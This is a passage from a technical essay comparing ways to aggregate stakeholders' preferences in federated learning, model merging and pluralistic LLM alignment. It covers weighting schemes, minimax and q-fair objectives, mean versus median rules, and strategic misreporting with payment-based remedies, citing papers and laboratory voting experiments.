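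Weighting by records removes the gain from splitting records across accounts, because two accounts with 500 records each weigh as much as one with 1,000. But it rewards participants for inflating their counts, and since the server never sees the data, they can do this by copying records or reporting a false number. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested this on two tasks, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays and recognising handwritten digits. In one set of attacks, a single client declared 10 million examples, which gave it over 99% of the weight in the digit task, where the dataset has only 60,000 training images. Accuracy collapsed quickly under the weighted mean, and also under the weighted median and trimmed mean, which are designed to withstand hostile participants.

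One vote per person gives organisations a reason to inflate their membership lists, and two organisations may both claim to speak for the same person. Square-root weights bring back the incentive to split. An association of 10,000 members has a weight of 100, but if it divides into four chapters of 2,500, each has a weight of 50, for a total of 200.

### When weight becomes control

If the stakeholder at 16 has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, the weighted mean is 0.1 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 6) + 0.6 × 16 = 10.5. The weighted median is 16, and the other four reports don't affect it.

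If one stakeholder holds more than half the weight, the weighted median is always that stakeholder's report. A weighted median is a value m for which the reports below m hold at most half the total weight, and so do the reports above m. Suppose stakeholder i reports x and holds more than half the weight. No value greater than x can be a weighted median, because the reports below it include x and so hold more than half the weight, and no value less than x can be one, because the reports above it include x. The value x itself qualifies, since the other stakeholders together hold less than half. In a coordinate-wise median, this argument applies to each parameter separately, so the combined model is stakeholder i's model.

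A stakeholder who holds more than half the total weight always determines the weighted median. If the stakeholder holds less than half and all the others report the same value, that value is the median. At exactly half, the result can depend on how the software breaks ties.

A weighted mean has no threshold. If the stakeholder at 16 holds weight w and the others share the rest equally, the mean is 2.25 + 13.75w, where 2.25 is the average of the other four peaks. Each extra hundredth of weight moves the outcome by 0.1375, while the median stays still and then jumps:

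| Weight of the stakeholder at 16 | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.00 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 7.75 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 8.99 | 6 |
| 0.51 | 9.26 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 10.50 | 16 |

Under the mean, the other four stakeholders keep some influence until w reaches 1, at least if everyone reports honestly, whereas under the median they lose all of it as w rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

When a stakeholder holds less than half the weight, that weight can be a poor guide to its influence on a median. In the medical example, any two of the three participants together hold more than half the weight, whether we count participants (equal weights) or people (weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30). The weighted median is therefore the middle report in both cases. Counting records would make the insurer a dictator, meaning that its report would always be the median. Such dictators also occur among real hospitals.

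Portnoy and colleagues prevent them by capping the counts. They choose the highest cap at which the top tenth of participants hold no more than half the weight. Without attackers, capped weights gave about the same accuracy as the full counts, while ignoring the counts lowered it, especially under the median. With attackers, the capped median and trimmed mean remained accurate. In the running example, capping the large stakeholder's count at three times the others' instead of six lowers its share to 3/7, and the weighted median falls from 16 to 6. But a stakeholder who registers twice, with a capped count of three each time, regains its 0.6 share, so a cap works only if the organiser also checks identities.

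### Minimax and q-fair weights

Fixed weights take no account of how well the combined model turns out to serve each stakeholder. Adaptive weights do, usually by giving more weight to whoever is worst served. Mohri and colleagues proposed an early version for federated learning, the minimax objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(\theta)$$

Here θ is the combined model, L_k is stakeholder k's loss and Λ is the set of weightings that the organiser considers possible. If Λ contains every weighting, the maximum puts all the weight on the stakeholder with the highest loss, so training minimises the largest loss. With distance from the peak as the loss, the running example gives 8, halfway between 0 and 16, and the stakeholders at 1, 2 and 6 have no influence.

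A less obvious problem is that minimax favours stakeholders who are hard to predict, even when everyone is honest. In an example from Mohri and colleagues, two clients answer the same yes-or-no question. The first always answers yes, and the second answers yes half the time, at random. With equal weights, the best model gives yes a probability of 3/4, and the clients' losses are 0.29 and 0.84. The minimax model gives yes a probability of 1/2, which makes both losses 0.69. That is exactly the model the second client would have trained alone, and no model can bring its loss any lower. The first client's loss could have been zero.

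It also depends on estimating each stakeholder's loss accurately. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the theoretical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and is loose when clients have only a few hundred each. When there are many clients, Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping them into clusters, so somebody has to decide which clients belong together.

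Li and colleagues softened the minimax objective with a parameter q:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, L_k(\theta)^{q+1}$$

Differentiating the q-fair objective shows that stakeholder k has an effective weight of p_k L_k^q, where p_k is its ordinary weight and L_k is its loss. At q = 0, the effective weights equal the ordinary weights. At q = 1, doubling a stakeholder's loss doubles its effective weight, and as q grows, the result approaches minimax. With squared distance as the loss and equal p_k, the running example gives 5 at q = 0, about 7.1 at q = 1 and 8 in the limit. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the q-fair objective reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average without lowering average accuracy.

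Both objectives rely on losses that participants report themselves. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when one participant lies, using census data in which people with doctorates formed a small group. When that group added a constant to its reported loss, it gained nearly complete control over the minimax and q-fair models, whose performance fell almost to that of a model trained on the doctorate data alone.

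Their own method, FedMGDA+, ignores the size of each participant's loss and uses only the direction of its gradient, which shows how to change the model to reduce that loss. Adding a constant to a loss does not change its gradient, and scaling every gradient to length one cancels the effect of multiplying a loss by a positive number. The server then picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the step is small enough, the resulting update harms no participant. The false reports in the doctorate experiment had no effect on the method.

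For conflicting values, this protection amounts to a veto. If training in the running example starts from 0, the stakeholder with a peak there objects to every move, and the model stays at 0. The model also stays where it starts from any other point between 0 and 16, so whoever supplies the starting model decides the outcome. An attacker can use the veto too. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) simulated ten clients and an attacker who sent roughly the opposite of one client's gradient. Capping the weights gave the clients much higher accuracy under attack and made little difference when nobody attacked. FedMGDA+ similarly limits how far the weights can move from their starting values.

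Some adaptive schemes do the opposite and give more weight to participants with a low loss. The method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) does this by choosing weights that minimise the weighted loss, and one version excludes a fixed number of participants entirely. This makes sense if a high loss indicates faulty or hostile data, but if it reflects unusual values, the method reduces or removes the influence of the people to whom the minimax objective would give the most weight. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) identify fairness across devices and robustness to attack as competing constraints when participants' data differ.

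### Adaptive weights in federated preference learning

Two studies by the same team apply adaptive weights to the values of language models, but they combine scores rather than parameter vectors. A central model answers survey questions, and each group scores the answers by locally running a predictor of its own preferences. A server combines the scores into one reward and trains the model on it by reinforcement learning.

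The method keeps a running average h_g of each group's past scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and sets its weight to

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

A group whose average score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight. The combined reward for an answer is the logarithm of the mean of exp(α_g r_g) over all groups, where α_g is the group's weight and r_g is its score for the answer. When the groups' scores are similar enough, the server switches to a plain average. It measures similarity with a fairness index, 1/(1 + c²) averaged over questions, where c is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean.

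In the first study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and treated each country as one group. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, either to predict how a group's answers would be distributed or to rank the options by popularity. They compared adaptive weights with the average, the minimum and the maximum of the groups' scores, and with ordinary fine-tuning.

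On the prediction task, adaptive weights and plain averaging mostly gave the same results because the method switches to averaging once the fairness index reaches 0.9, and the scores were usually even enough to meet that threshold. An index of 0.9 allows the standard deviation to be as much as a third of the mean. On the ranking task, with a Borda score as the reward, adaptive weights raised the groups' average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst-served group's score from 0.47 to 0.45. This comparison does not support the paper's conclusion that adaptive weights help the worst-served groups.

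The second study, by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99, so that adaptive weights stay on until the standard deviation falls to about a tenth of the mean. It added two more models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and a second dataset, OpinionQA, whose groups are Americans divided by traits such as religion, income and party. The baselines were the untrained model, ordinary fine-tuning on the most common answer, averaging, and minimum aggregation, which uses only the lowest group score for each answer. On the ranking task, the scores were as follows, with the average over all groups first and the worst-served group second:

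| Model and groups | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama, countries | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen, countries | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Gemma, US groups | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama, US groups | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
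| Qwen, US groups | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 28% for the worst-served group comes from the first row, where the score rises from 0.359 with averaging to 0.461 with APPA. The worst-served country scored 0.434 before any training, so much of this gain reverses a loss caused by averaging, and APPA's improvement over the untrained model is about 6%. Among US groups, the gain over averaging was only 2% to 10%, and for Gemma and Qwen ordinary fine-tuning served the worst-served group slightly better than APPA did. When the models predicted the distribution of each country's answers, the worst-served country gained about 4% over averaging with Gemma and Llama, and 15% with Qwen.

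Minimum aggregation scores an answer by its lowest group score and ignores the other groups' scores. Compared with averaging, it raised the worst score by 0.014 and lowered the average by 0.075 with Llama and countries. It lowered the average in three of the six comparisons and raised it slightly in the other three. APPA beat it on the average in all six and on the worst score in four. With Qwen predicting the distribution of answers among US groups, however, minimum aggregation had the higher average, at 0.82 compared with 0.78.

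These results are encouraging, but they come from small models and multiple-choice questions. The scores also measure agreement with each group's preference predictor, not with the people in the group. Because every country counts once, India has the same starting weight as Canada. Adaptive weights change each group's influence, but the organiser still decides what counts as a group.

### The reward for looking badly served

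With adaptive weights of this kind, a group can gain influence by appearing worse served than it is. Suppose eight groups all score the model's answers at 0.5 on average, so each has a weight of 1/8. One of them starts subtracting 0.2 from every score it sends. Its running average falls to 0.3, and its weight under the APPA formula rises to 0.51. The fairness index falls to about 0.98, low enough to keep the adaptive weights on. The group's ranking of the answers hasn't changed, so it pushes the model in the same direction with four times the weight. The server cannot check the scores because the preference data are private. Neither study tested a group that misreports.

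A group can also gain this advantage without lying. As with the coin-tossing client, if its predictor is poor or its members' answers are hard to match, its scores stay low no matter how well the model serves it, so its weight stays high.

Annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences even when the weights are fixed. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing methods of training on human preferences are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Adaptive weights add a second way to gain, because a low score raises the group's weight as well as marking down an answer.

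The organiser can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by independently measuring how well the model serves each group, for example by comparing its answers with survey responses that the group's representatives did not collect. Capping the weights also helps. With eight groups and a cap of 0.25, a group that exaggerates can at most double its influence. The cap also limits the help available to a group that really is badly served, so the organiser has to set it according to how reliable the scores are.

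## Taking the mean

Once the weights are settled, the organiser has to choose a rule, and most systems use the mean. The usual argument is that the mean minimises total dissatisfaction. This is true only if every stakeholder's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their peak, and if stakeholders report their peaks truthfully.

### Least squares and total welfare

Suppose that an outcome x costs stakeholder i a loss of (x − p_i)², where p_i is the stakeholder's peak. The derivative of the total loss is 2Σ(x − p_i), which is zero exactly when x is the mean of the peaks, m. For any other outcome,

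$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x-p_i)^2 \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}(m-p_i)^2 \;+\; n\,(x-m)^2$$

so the total rises with the square of the distance from the mean. In the running example, with peaks at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 16, the total squared loss is 172 at the mean of 5, 192 at the trimmed mean of 3 and 217 at the median of 2.

If the loss is plain distance, the totals are 24, 22 and 21, so the order reverses. Squaring makes one large loss count for more than several small ones. Moving the outcome from 5 to 2 lowers the combined squared loss of the three lowest stakeholders by 45 but raises the squared loss of the stakeholder at 16 by 75.

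With three or more stakeholders, no other smooth loss function makes the mean optimal for every possible set of peaks. Let d_i = x − p_i be the signed distance from stakeholder i's peak and ℓ_i(d_i) the loss. At the mean, the distances sum to zero, so for the mean to be optimal the slopes ℓ_i′(d_i) must also sum to zero whenever the distances do. Each slope is zero at the peak. Setting one distance to d, another to −d and the rest to zero gives ℓ_i′(d) = −ℓ_j′(−d) for every pair, which means that all stakeholders have the same slope function ℓ′. Using distances of a, b and −(a + b) then gives

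$$\ell'(a)+\ell'(b)=\ell'(a+b)$$

The only continuous solutions are straight lines through zero, so every stakeholder's loss must be quadratic with the same curvature. With two stakeholders, the mean is the midpoint, which is optimal for any shared symmetric loss that gets steeper with distance.

### Unequal stakes and Fisher merging

Now let stakeholders care to different degrees, so that stakeholder i's loss is c_i(x − p_i)². Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the curvature-weighted mean:

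$$x^{*}=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,p_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

If two stakeholders have peaks at 0 and 1 and curvatures of 1 and 9, the optimum is 9/10 = 0.9, where the total loss is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. At the plain mean of 0.5, the total loss is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the first stakeholder's loss by 0.56 but lowers the second's by 2.16.

This calculation requires comparing losses between people. The organiser cannot work out from any ranking of outcomes whether a curvature is 1 or 9, just as rankings could not determine the scale of a linear reward model.

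Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel introduced in 2022, approximates the curvature-weighted mean for neural networks. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization*, write it as

$$\theta^{*}=\Big(\sum_i F_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i F_i\,\theta_i\Big)$$

where θ_i is a fine-tuned model and F_i is its Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the model's probabilities change when its parameters change. They derive the formula by minimising the squared distance to every model, counting movement more heavily in directions to which a model is sensitive. For a large network the full matrix is too big to compute, so in practice engineers keep only its diagonal, which gives each parameter of each model its own weight.

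Lee and colleagues compared the two means on T5, a family of language models, after fine-tuning copies for six tasks such as recognising paraphrases and answering questions. On the smaller T5 model, plain averaging reached a mean accuracy of 67.6% and Fisher merging 72.6%. On the larger one, the figures were 62.5% and 69.9%, though Fisher merging was less accurate than plain averaging at recognising paraphrases (67.7% against 75.3%). Task arithmetic with a tuned scaling coefficient beat Fisher merging on both models, reaching 81.9% on the larger one.

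Fisher information is a poor substitute for how much a stakeholder cares when values conflict. In a model with a single parameter, the logit of answering yes to some question, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes, so it shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The two models from earlier gave yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, or logits of about 2.2 and −4.6. The plain mean of the logits gives yes a probability of 0.23, which favors the more certain model's answer. Weighting the logits by their Fisher information, 0.09 and 0.0099, raises that probability to 0.82. Fisher merging therefore favors the less certain model's answer, although neither stakeholder has said how much the question matters.

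An organiser could ask stakeholders for their curvatures, but each would have reason to overstate their own. If the stakeholder at 0 claims a curvature of 81 instead of 1, the optimum moves from 0.9 to 0.1.

### Axioms that single out the mean

One can also defend the mean without assuming anything about losses. With equal weights, it is anonymous and unanimous, and on a line it is also Pareto efficient and proportional.

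*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) adds a condition called cancellation of opposite changes. If one stakeholder's peak moves up and another's moves down by the same amount, the outcome must stay the same. Among rules with equal weights, only the mean satisfies both this condition and unanimity. In the running example, the peak at 16 can move down to 11 while the one at 0 moves up to 5. Then 11 can move to 7 and 1 to 5, then 7 to 5 and 2 to 4, and finally 6 to 5 and 4 to 5. All five peaks are now at 5, so the outcome is 5 by unanimity. By cancellation, none of the moves changed the outcome, so it must have been 5 from the start. With two further conditions on how the rule treats weights, the same approach singles out the weighted mean.

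The fairness of cancellation is debatable. It implies that a stakeholder who moves from 16 to 20 should affect the outcome as much as one who moves from 2 to 6, even though the first was already far above everyone else. Renault and Trannoy contrast it with an axiom of Ching's, which requires two new stakeholders at opposite ends of the permitted range to offset each other. If the range is 0 to 20, adding peaks at 0 and 20 leaves the median at 2 but raises the mean from 5 to about 6.4. No unanimous rule can satisfy both axioms, so anyone choosing a rule has to decide whether the size of a disagreement should count or only its direction.

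### The mean voter theorem

When outcomes lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, no alternative can win a simple majority against the median. With several parameters, there is usually no outcome that would survive a majority vote against every alternative. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved that in this setting, under certain conditions, no alternative can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favourite outcome.

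One condition is that, for any two outcomes, a flat boundary separates the stakeholders who prefer the first from those who prefer the second. This is true if everyone prefers the outcome nearer their own peak, since the boundary is then the plane halfway between the two. The other condition is about how the peaks are spread, and it is met if their density is log-concave. This means that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards, as with a normal distribution or an even spread over a convex region.

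Suppose someone proposes to replace the mean with another outcome. A plane separates the proposal's supporters from the mean. If the density of stakeholders is log-concave, the supporters' side of the plane can hold at most 1 − 1/e of the stakeholders, or about 63.2%, so the proposal falls short of a 64% majority.

Log-concave densities have a single hump and no heavy tails, so many electorates with conflicting values don't qualify. If 70% of stakeholders are at 0 and 30% are at 10, the mean is 3, and 70% would vote to replace it with 2. The theorem also assumes a continuous population, so it gives no guarantee for a handful of models. In the running example the mean happens to survive, because only three stakeholders in five (60%) want a lower value.

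### Exaggerating to move the mean

So far all stakeholders have told the truth. If reports have no limits, a single stakeholder who knows the others' reports can place the mean anywhere. The stakeholder at 6 can move the mean to 6 by reporting 11, since (0 + 1 + 2 + 11 + 16)/5 = 6. The stakeholder at 16 could move it to 16 by reporting 71, and the one at 0 could move it to 0 by reporting −25.

The same arithmetic works for whole models. A participant who wants the plain mean of n models to equal θ* submits nθ* minus the sum of the other models' parameter vectors. The submitted model may be useless on its own, since only the average has to work. If the other models are public downloads, the participant can compute the submission directly. In repeated rounds, any participant who sees the average can multiply it by n and subtract their own submission to find the sum of the others.

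If several stakeholders do this, their reports escalate. Once the stakeholder at 6 has reported 11, the one at 16 must report 66 to bring the outcome to 16, and the one at 0 must then report −80 to bring it back to 0. No set of reports is stable, because any stakeholder whose peak differs from the outcome can move the outcome to that peak.

### The equilibrium when reports are bounded

An organiser can stop the escalation by limiting reports to a range. With five stakeholders and a range of 0 to 20, each report contributes between 0 and 4 to the mean. A stakeholder who wants a higher outcome should raise their report until the outcome reaches their peak or the report reaches 20. One who wants a lower outcome should do the reverse.

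In the running example, the stakeholders at 0, 1 and 2 report 0 and the one at 16 reports 20. The stakeholder at 6 then gets 6 by reporting 10, since (0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 20)/5 = 6. Nobody can do better by changing only their own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

No other outcome is stable. If the outcome were between 2 and 6, for example, two stakeholders would want more and report 20, while the other three would report 0. The mean would then be 8, which is outside that range. If it were between 6 and 16, only one would want more, and the mean would be 4, again outside the range. An outcome at a stakeholder's peak is stable only if that stakeholder can bring the mean to the peak with a permitted report, which is possible only at 6.

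Renault and Trannoy give a general formula for the equilibrium. With equal weights, it is the median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed points that divide the range into n equal parts. Here the fixed points are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the nine numbers in order are

$$0,\;1,\;2,\;4,\;\mathbf{6},\;8,\;12,\;16,\;16$$

To see why, suppose k stakeholders want more than the equilibrium outcome. They all report 20, so the outcome is at least 4k. At least k of the four fixed points are therefore at or below the outcome, and at most 4 − k are above it. The k stakeholders' peaks are also above it, so at most four of the nine numbers are above the outcome. By symmetry, at most four are below it, so the outcome is the median.

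Medians of this kind are strategyproof, by Moulin's theorem. The organiser could therefore ask for true peaks and compute the median with the fixed points added. This would give the same outcome as a bounded mean with fully strategic stakeholders, but more transparently and without anyone having to guess what others will report.

The range now does much of the work:

| Permitted range | Fixed points | Equilibrium outcome |
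|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 6 |
| 0 to 100 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 16 |
| −20 to 20 | −12, −4, 4, 12 | 2 |

Extending the range upwards to 100 lets the stakeholder at 16 win outright by reporting 80. A range symmetric around 0 gives the ordinary median instead. The last row applies if the pre-trained model has the value 0 and the server limits how far each parameter can move from it in either direction. Such a limit can change the outcome as much as a change of rule, though an organiser may see it as a technical safeguard.

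With unequal weights, the added points are cumulative weights, counted down from the stakeholder with the highest peak. Suppose again that the stakeholder at 16 has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. On the range from 0 to 20, the points are 12, 14, 16 and 18. The equilibrium is 12, compared with 10.5 under truthful reports and 16 under the weighted median. So even when stakeholders are strategic, the bounded mean leaves the minority some influence against a stakeholder with most of the weight.

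Renault and Trannoy also limit how far strategy can move the outcome in a large population. Let reports range from 0 to 1, and let H(y) be the share of the total weight held by stakeholders whose peaks are above y. In equilibrium these stakeholders report 1 and the others 0, so the outcome y* satisfies y* = H(y*). The true mean μ equals the area under H. Because H never rises, it is at least y* to the left of y*, and to the right it is at most y*. Hence

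$$y^{*2}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;2y^{*}-y^{*2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-\sqrt{1-\mu}\;\le\;y^{*}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mu}$$

If the true mean is 0.5, the strategic outcome lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, whereas the median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. This narrower range is an advantage in a polarised population. The advantage weakens when the true mean is below 0.25 or above 0.75, because stakeholders near the middle then have more room to exaggerate than those near the closer end of the scale. The median can also be closer to the true mean than the strategic outcome is. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, 60% of stakeholders are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the rest are at 0.4. The true mean is 0.28, the median is about 0.33 and the strategic mean is 0.4.

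These results cover a single parameter. They extend to several parameters if each has its own range and stakeholders judge each one separately. A limit on the total size of an update makes each parameter's range depend on the others, so the equilibrium may not be unique.

### Small gains in large electorates

The mean is not strategyproof, but *Threshold Strategy-Proofness* (Peters, Ehlers and Storcken, 2004) shows that it meets a weaker standard. A rule is threshold strategy-proof if, once the electorate is large enough, no voter can gain more than a limited amount by misreporting. The paper assumes that small changes in the outcome cause only limited changes in a voter's satisfaction. An anonymous rule then meets the standard exactly when each voter's influence shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. With at least five voters, the mean is the only anonymous and unanimous rule that meets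 the standard with the fewest possible voters.

That minimum is simple to derive on a line. If all n voters start at 0 and move to 20 one at a time, a unanimous rule must also begin at 0 and end at 20, so at least one move must shift the outcome by 20/n or more. The mean shifts by exactly 20/n each time, so no unanimous rule can have a smaller maximum shift. If satisfaction falls by one unit for each unit of distance, then with 200 voters no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying. But a median can jump from 0 to 20 when one voter in an evenly divided electorate switches sides, however large the electorate is.

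This is a good defence of the Moral Machine average, where each person was one of 1.3 million. It is weak for five companies merging their models, because each can move the mean by up to a fifth of the range. However many voters there are, each does slightly better by exaggerating, and if all of them do, the outcome can be off by as much as 0.21 on a range from 0 to 1. The defence therefore depends on people not bothering to exaggerate for a tiny gain.

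### Mean voting in the laboratory

People exaggerate under the mean, though less consistently than theory predicts. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) asked participants to vote on the quantity of a public good, and the mean of the votes set the outcome. They assigned participants' preferences, so they could tell when a vote was insincere. Renault and Trannoy, who describe this as the first experiment on manipulating the mean, report that misrepresentation was not strong and that the outcome fell between the truthful and the strategic predictions.

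Later experiments found more exaggeration, especially with practice. *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 168 students, in groups of 21, were given positions on a line from 0 to 20 and voted 25 times. Students were paid less the further the mean vote was from their position. Among those who knew how the positions were distributed, 44.4% of votes were at the strategically correct end of the line and 8.9% exactly matched the student's own position. In the first five rounds, when students didn't see the results, about a quarter of votes were strategic. Students near the ends exaggerated in 58% of cases and those near the centre in 23%, so the moderates gave up some of their potential influence.

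The outcomes settled near 10. Positions were spread evenly around 10, so the truthful mean and the equilibrium were the same. In a lopsided electorate such as the running example, they differ, so this result is not evidence that exaggeration is harmless.

De Sinopoli and colleagues then repeated the game with 84 new students, using the median as the voting rule. Only 19.6% of votes were exactly sincere, even though sincerity is always a best response under that rule, and the share did not rise with experience. A strategyproof rule does not guarantee truthful reports. Most participants cannot change the median by voting differently, so they have little to lose by misreporting and few chances to learn.

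*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) tests a case closer to merging models, where the outcome has several components. The experiment put 120 people into groups of five, and each group divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean, and the other half used a normalised median, which takes the median for each project and scales the three results to add up to 100. Each group played with three sets of preferences, for five rounds in which members knew only their own favourite division and then for three in which they knew everyone's.

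Under the mean, 5.7% of votes were sincere and 35.8% exactly matched the predicted equilibrium vote, which usually meant putting all the money on one project. Sincere voting fell from 21% in the first round without information to 2% in the fifth. Far fewer people found the best strategy when it was to vote for an extreme other than the nearest one. Under the normalised median, 19% of votes were sincere.

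| Result | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round, all rounds | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Average payoff per round, full information | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| Pareto efficient outcomes, full information | 65% | 89% |

Puppe and Rollmann chose the preferences so that the predicted equilibrium outcome was the same under both rules. The differences therefore come from how people played. Every mistake changes the result under the mean, but many mistakes have no effect under the median.

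The payoffs favoured the median, however. They dropped steeply just outside a participant's peak and then levelled off, so landing exactly on one person's peak was worth a lot. The mean is optimal under quadratic loss, where the largest distances matter most instead. Measured by total distance from the peaks, the normalised median still did better, but only just significantly (p = 0.049). The experiment is stronger evidence that the mean performs poorly among imperfect strategists than that it performs poorly for every kind of stakeholder.

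Outside the laboratory, Renault and Trannoy point to a French training tax that firms can divide among schools and universities. The overall split of the money is a weighted mean of the firms' choices. As the equilibrium predicts, firms (particularly small ones) typically give everything to one institution.

### Participants who scale their gradients

In federated learning, participants can exaggerate by sending larger gradients. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show that this pays even for a client who cares only about how well the model fits its own data. They give an example with four clients and one parameter, x. Leaving out constants, the clients' losses are

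$$x^2,\qquad (x-1)^2,\qquad 3(x-2)^2,\qquad (x-0.5)^2$$

If the server averages the true gradients at each step, training ends where they cancel out, at x = 5/4. This is the curvature-weighted mean, in which the third client counts three times. Averaging gradients over many rounds thus reaches the welfare optimum, whereas averaging the finished models once gives 0.875.

The first client can exploit the same property. If it triples its gradient from 2x to 6x, it behaves as if its loss were 3x², and training ends at x = 15/16. Its loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third client's loss, excluding its constant term, rises from 1.69 to 3.39. Scaling up a gradient has the same effect as overstating the loss's curvature, so the server cannot distinguish a client that exaggerates from one with more at stake.

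Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, work out the effect for N agents who are estimating a shared mean. If one agent multiplies its gradients by a, its own squared error eventually shrinks by a factor of (N/(a + N − 1))². The average squared error across all agents rises by

$$\Big(\frac{a-1}{a+N-1}\Big)^{2}\,\lVert \mu-\mu_i\rVert^{2}$$

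where μ is the true overall mean and μ_i is the agent's own. If the stakeholder at 16 in the running example triples its gradients, the outcome rises from 5 to about 8.1, exactly as if it had registered three times. Its squared error falls from 121 to about 62, and the average over all five stakeholders rises from 34.4 to about 44.3. Checking identities would not detect this.

Both teams propose payments to remove the incentive. In the scheme of Chakarov and colleagues, each client pays an amount proportional to the squared length of its gradient minus the average squared length of the others'. The payments sum to zero, so the server makes no profit. Tripling a gradient multiplies its squared length by nine, and if the constant of proportionality is large enough, the added payment exceeds the benefit. They tested the scheme on recognising handwriting, judging the sentiment of tweets and predicting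 characters in Shakespeare, using three clients, one of which scaled its gradients. In the handwriting and Shakespeare tasks, scaling benefited the client without payments but not with large enough ones. In the tweet task, scaling brought little benefit even without payments. When they replaced the mean with a coordinate-wise median, scaling had a smaller effect.

The scheme has a serious drawback when values conflict, because it charges honest dissenters. With squared distance as the loss and an outcome of 5, the truthful gradients in the running example are 10, 8, 6, −2 and −22. The stakeholder at 16 pays 433C at that step, where C is the payment constant, and the other four share the money, even though all five reported truthfully.

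Chen and Wang's version needs no server. Neighbouring agents compare how abruptly their parameters change between steps, and the one with the larger change pays the other. Chen and Wang prove that the total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training continues, and that truthful agents' payments shrink to zero. When two of five agents connected in a ring manipulated their gradients, the payments reduced the damage to the model's accuracy. But making reports more truthful requires a larger payment constant, which may deter some participants from joining.

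Payments work only on participants who respond to them. As Chen and Wang acknowledge, a malicious agent could even collect money by sending very small gradients. Both schemes also set the payment constant from an assumed limit on how much a participant can value a change in the model. A participant who values the change more than that can exaggerate and pay the charge, so an organiser who relies on payments has to decide whether to let people buy influence over the model's values.

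## Taking the median of each parameter

Under the mean, a stakeholder who wants a higher outcome gains by reporting a higher peak. The median removes this incentive when stakeholders are choosing a single number. With many parameters, it does so only if each stakeholder judges every parameter separately. Taking the median of each parameter can also produce a model that all stakeholders like less than the same alternative.

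### Strategyproofness on a line

In the running example the peaks are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 16, and the median is 2. The stakeholder at 6 wants a higher value but cannot raise the median by misreporting. Any report of 2 or higher leaves it at 2, a report of 1.5 lowers it to 1.5, and a report of 1 or less lowers it to 1.

The argument works for any odd number n of stakeholders. Let m be the median when stakeholder i reports truthfully, and suppose i's peak is above m. At least (n + 1)/2 reports are at or below m, and none of them is i's. Since i cannot change those reports, no report i makes can raise the median above m. If the median falls, i is worse off, because preferences are single-peaked. The same argument works in reverse for a peak below m, and a stakeholder whose peak is m already has the best outcome. The proof does not depend on the size of anyone's loss, and i does not need to know or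 guess the other reports.

Groups cannot gain by misreporting either. The median rises only if at least one stakeholder with a peak at or below m reports a value above m, and that stakeholder is worse off when it does.

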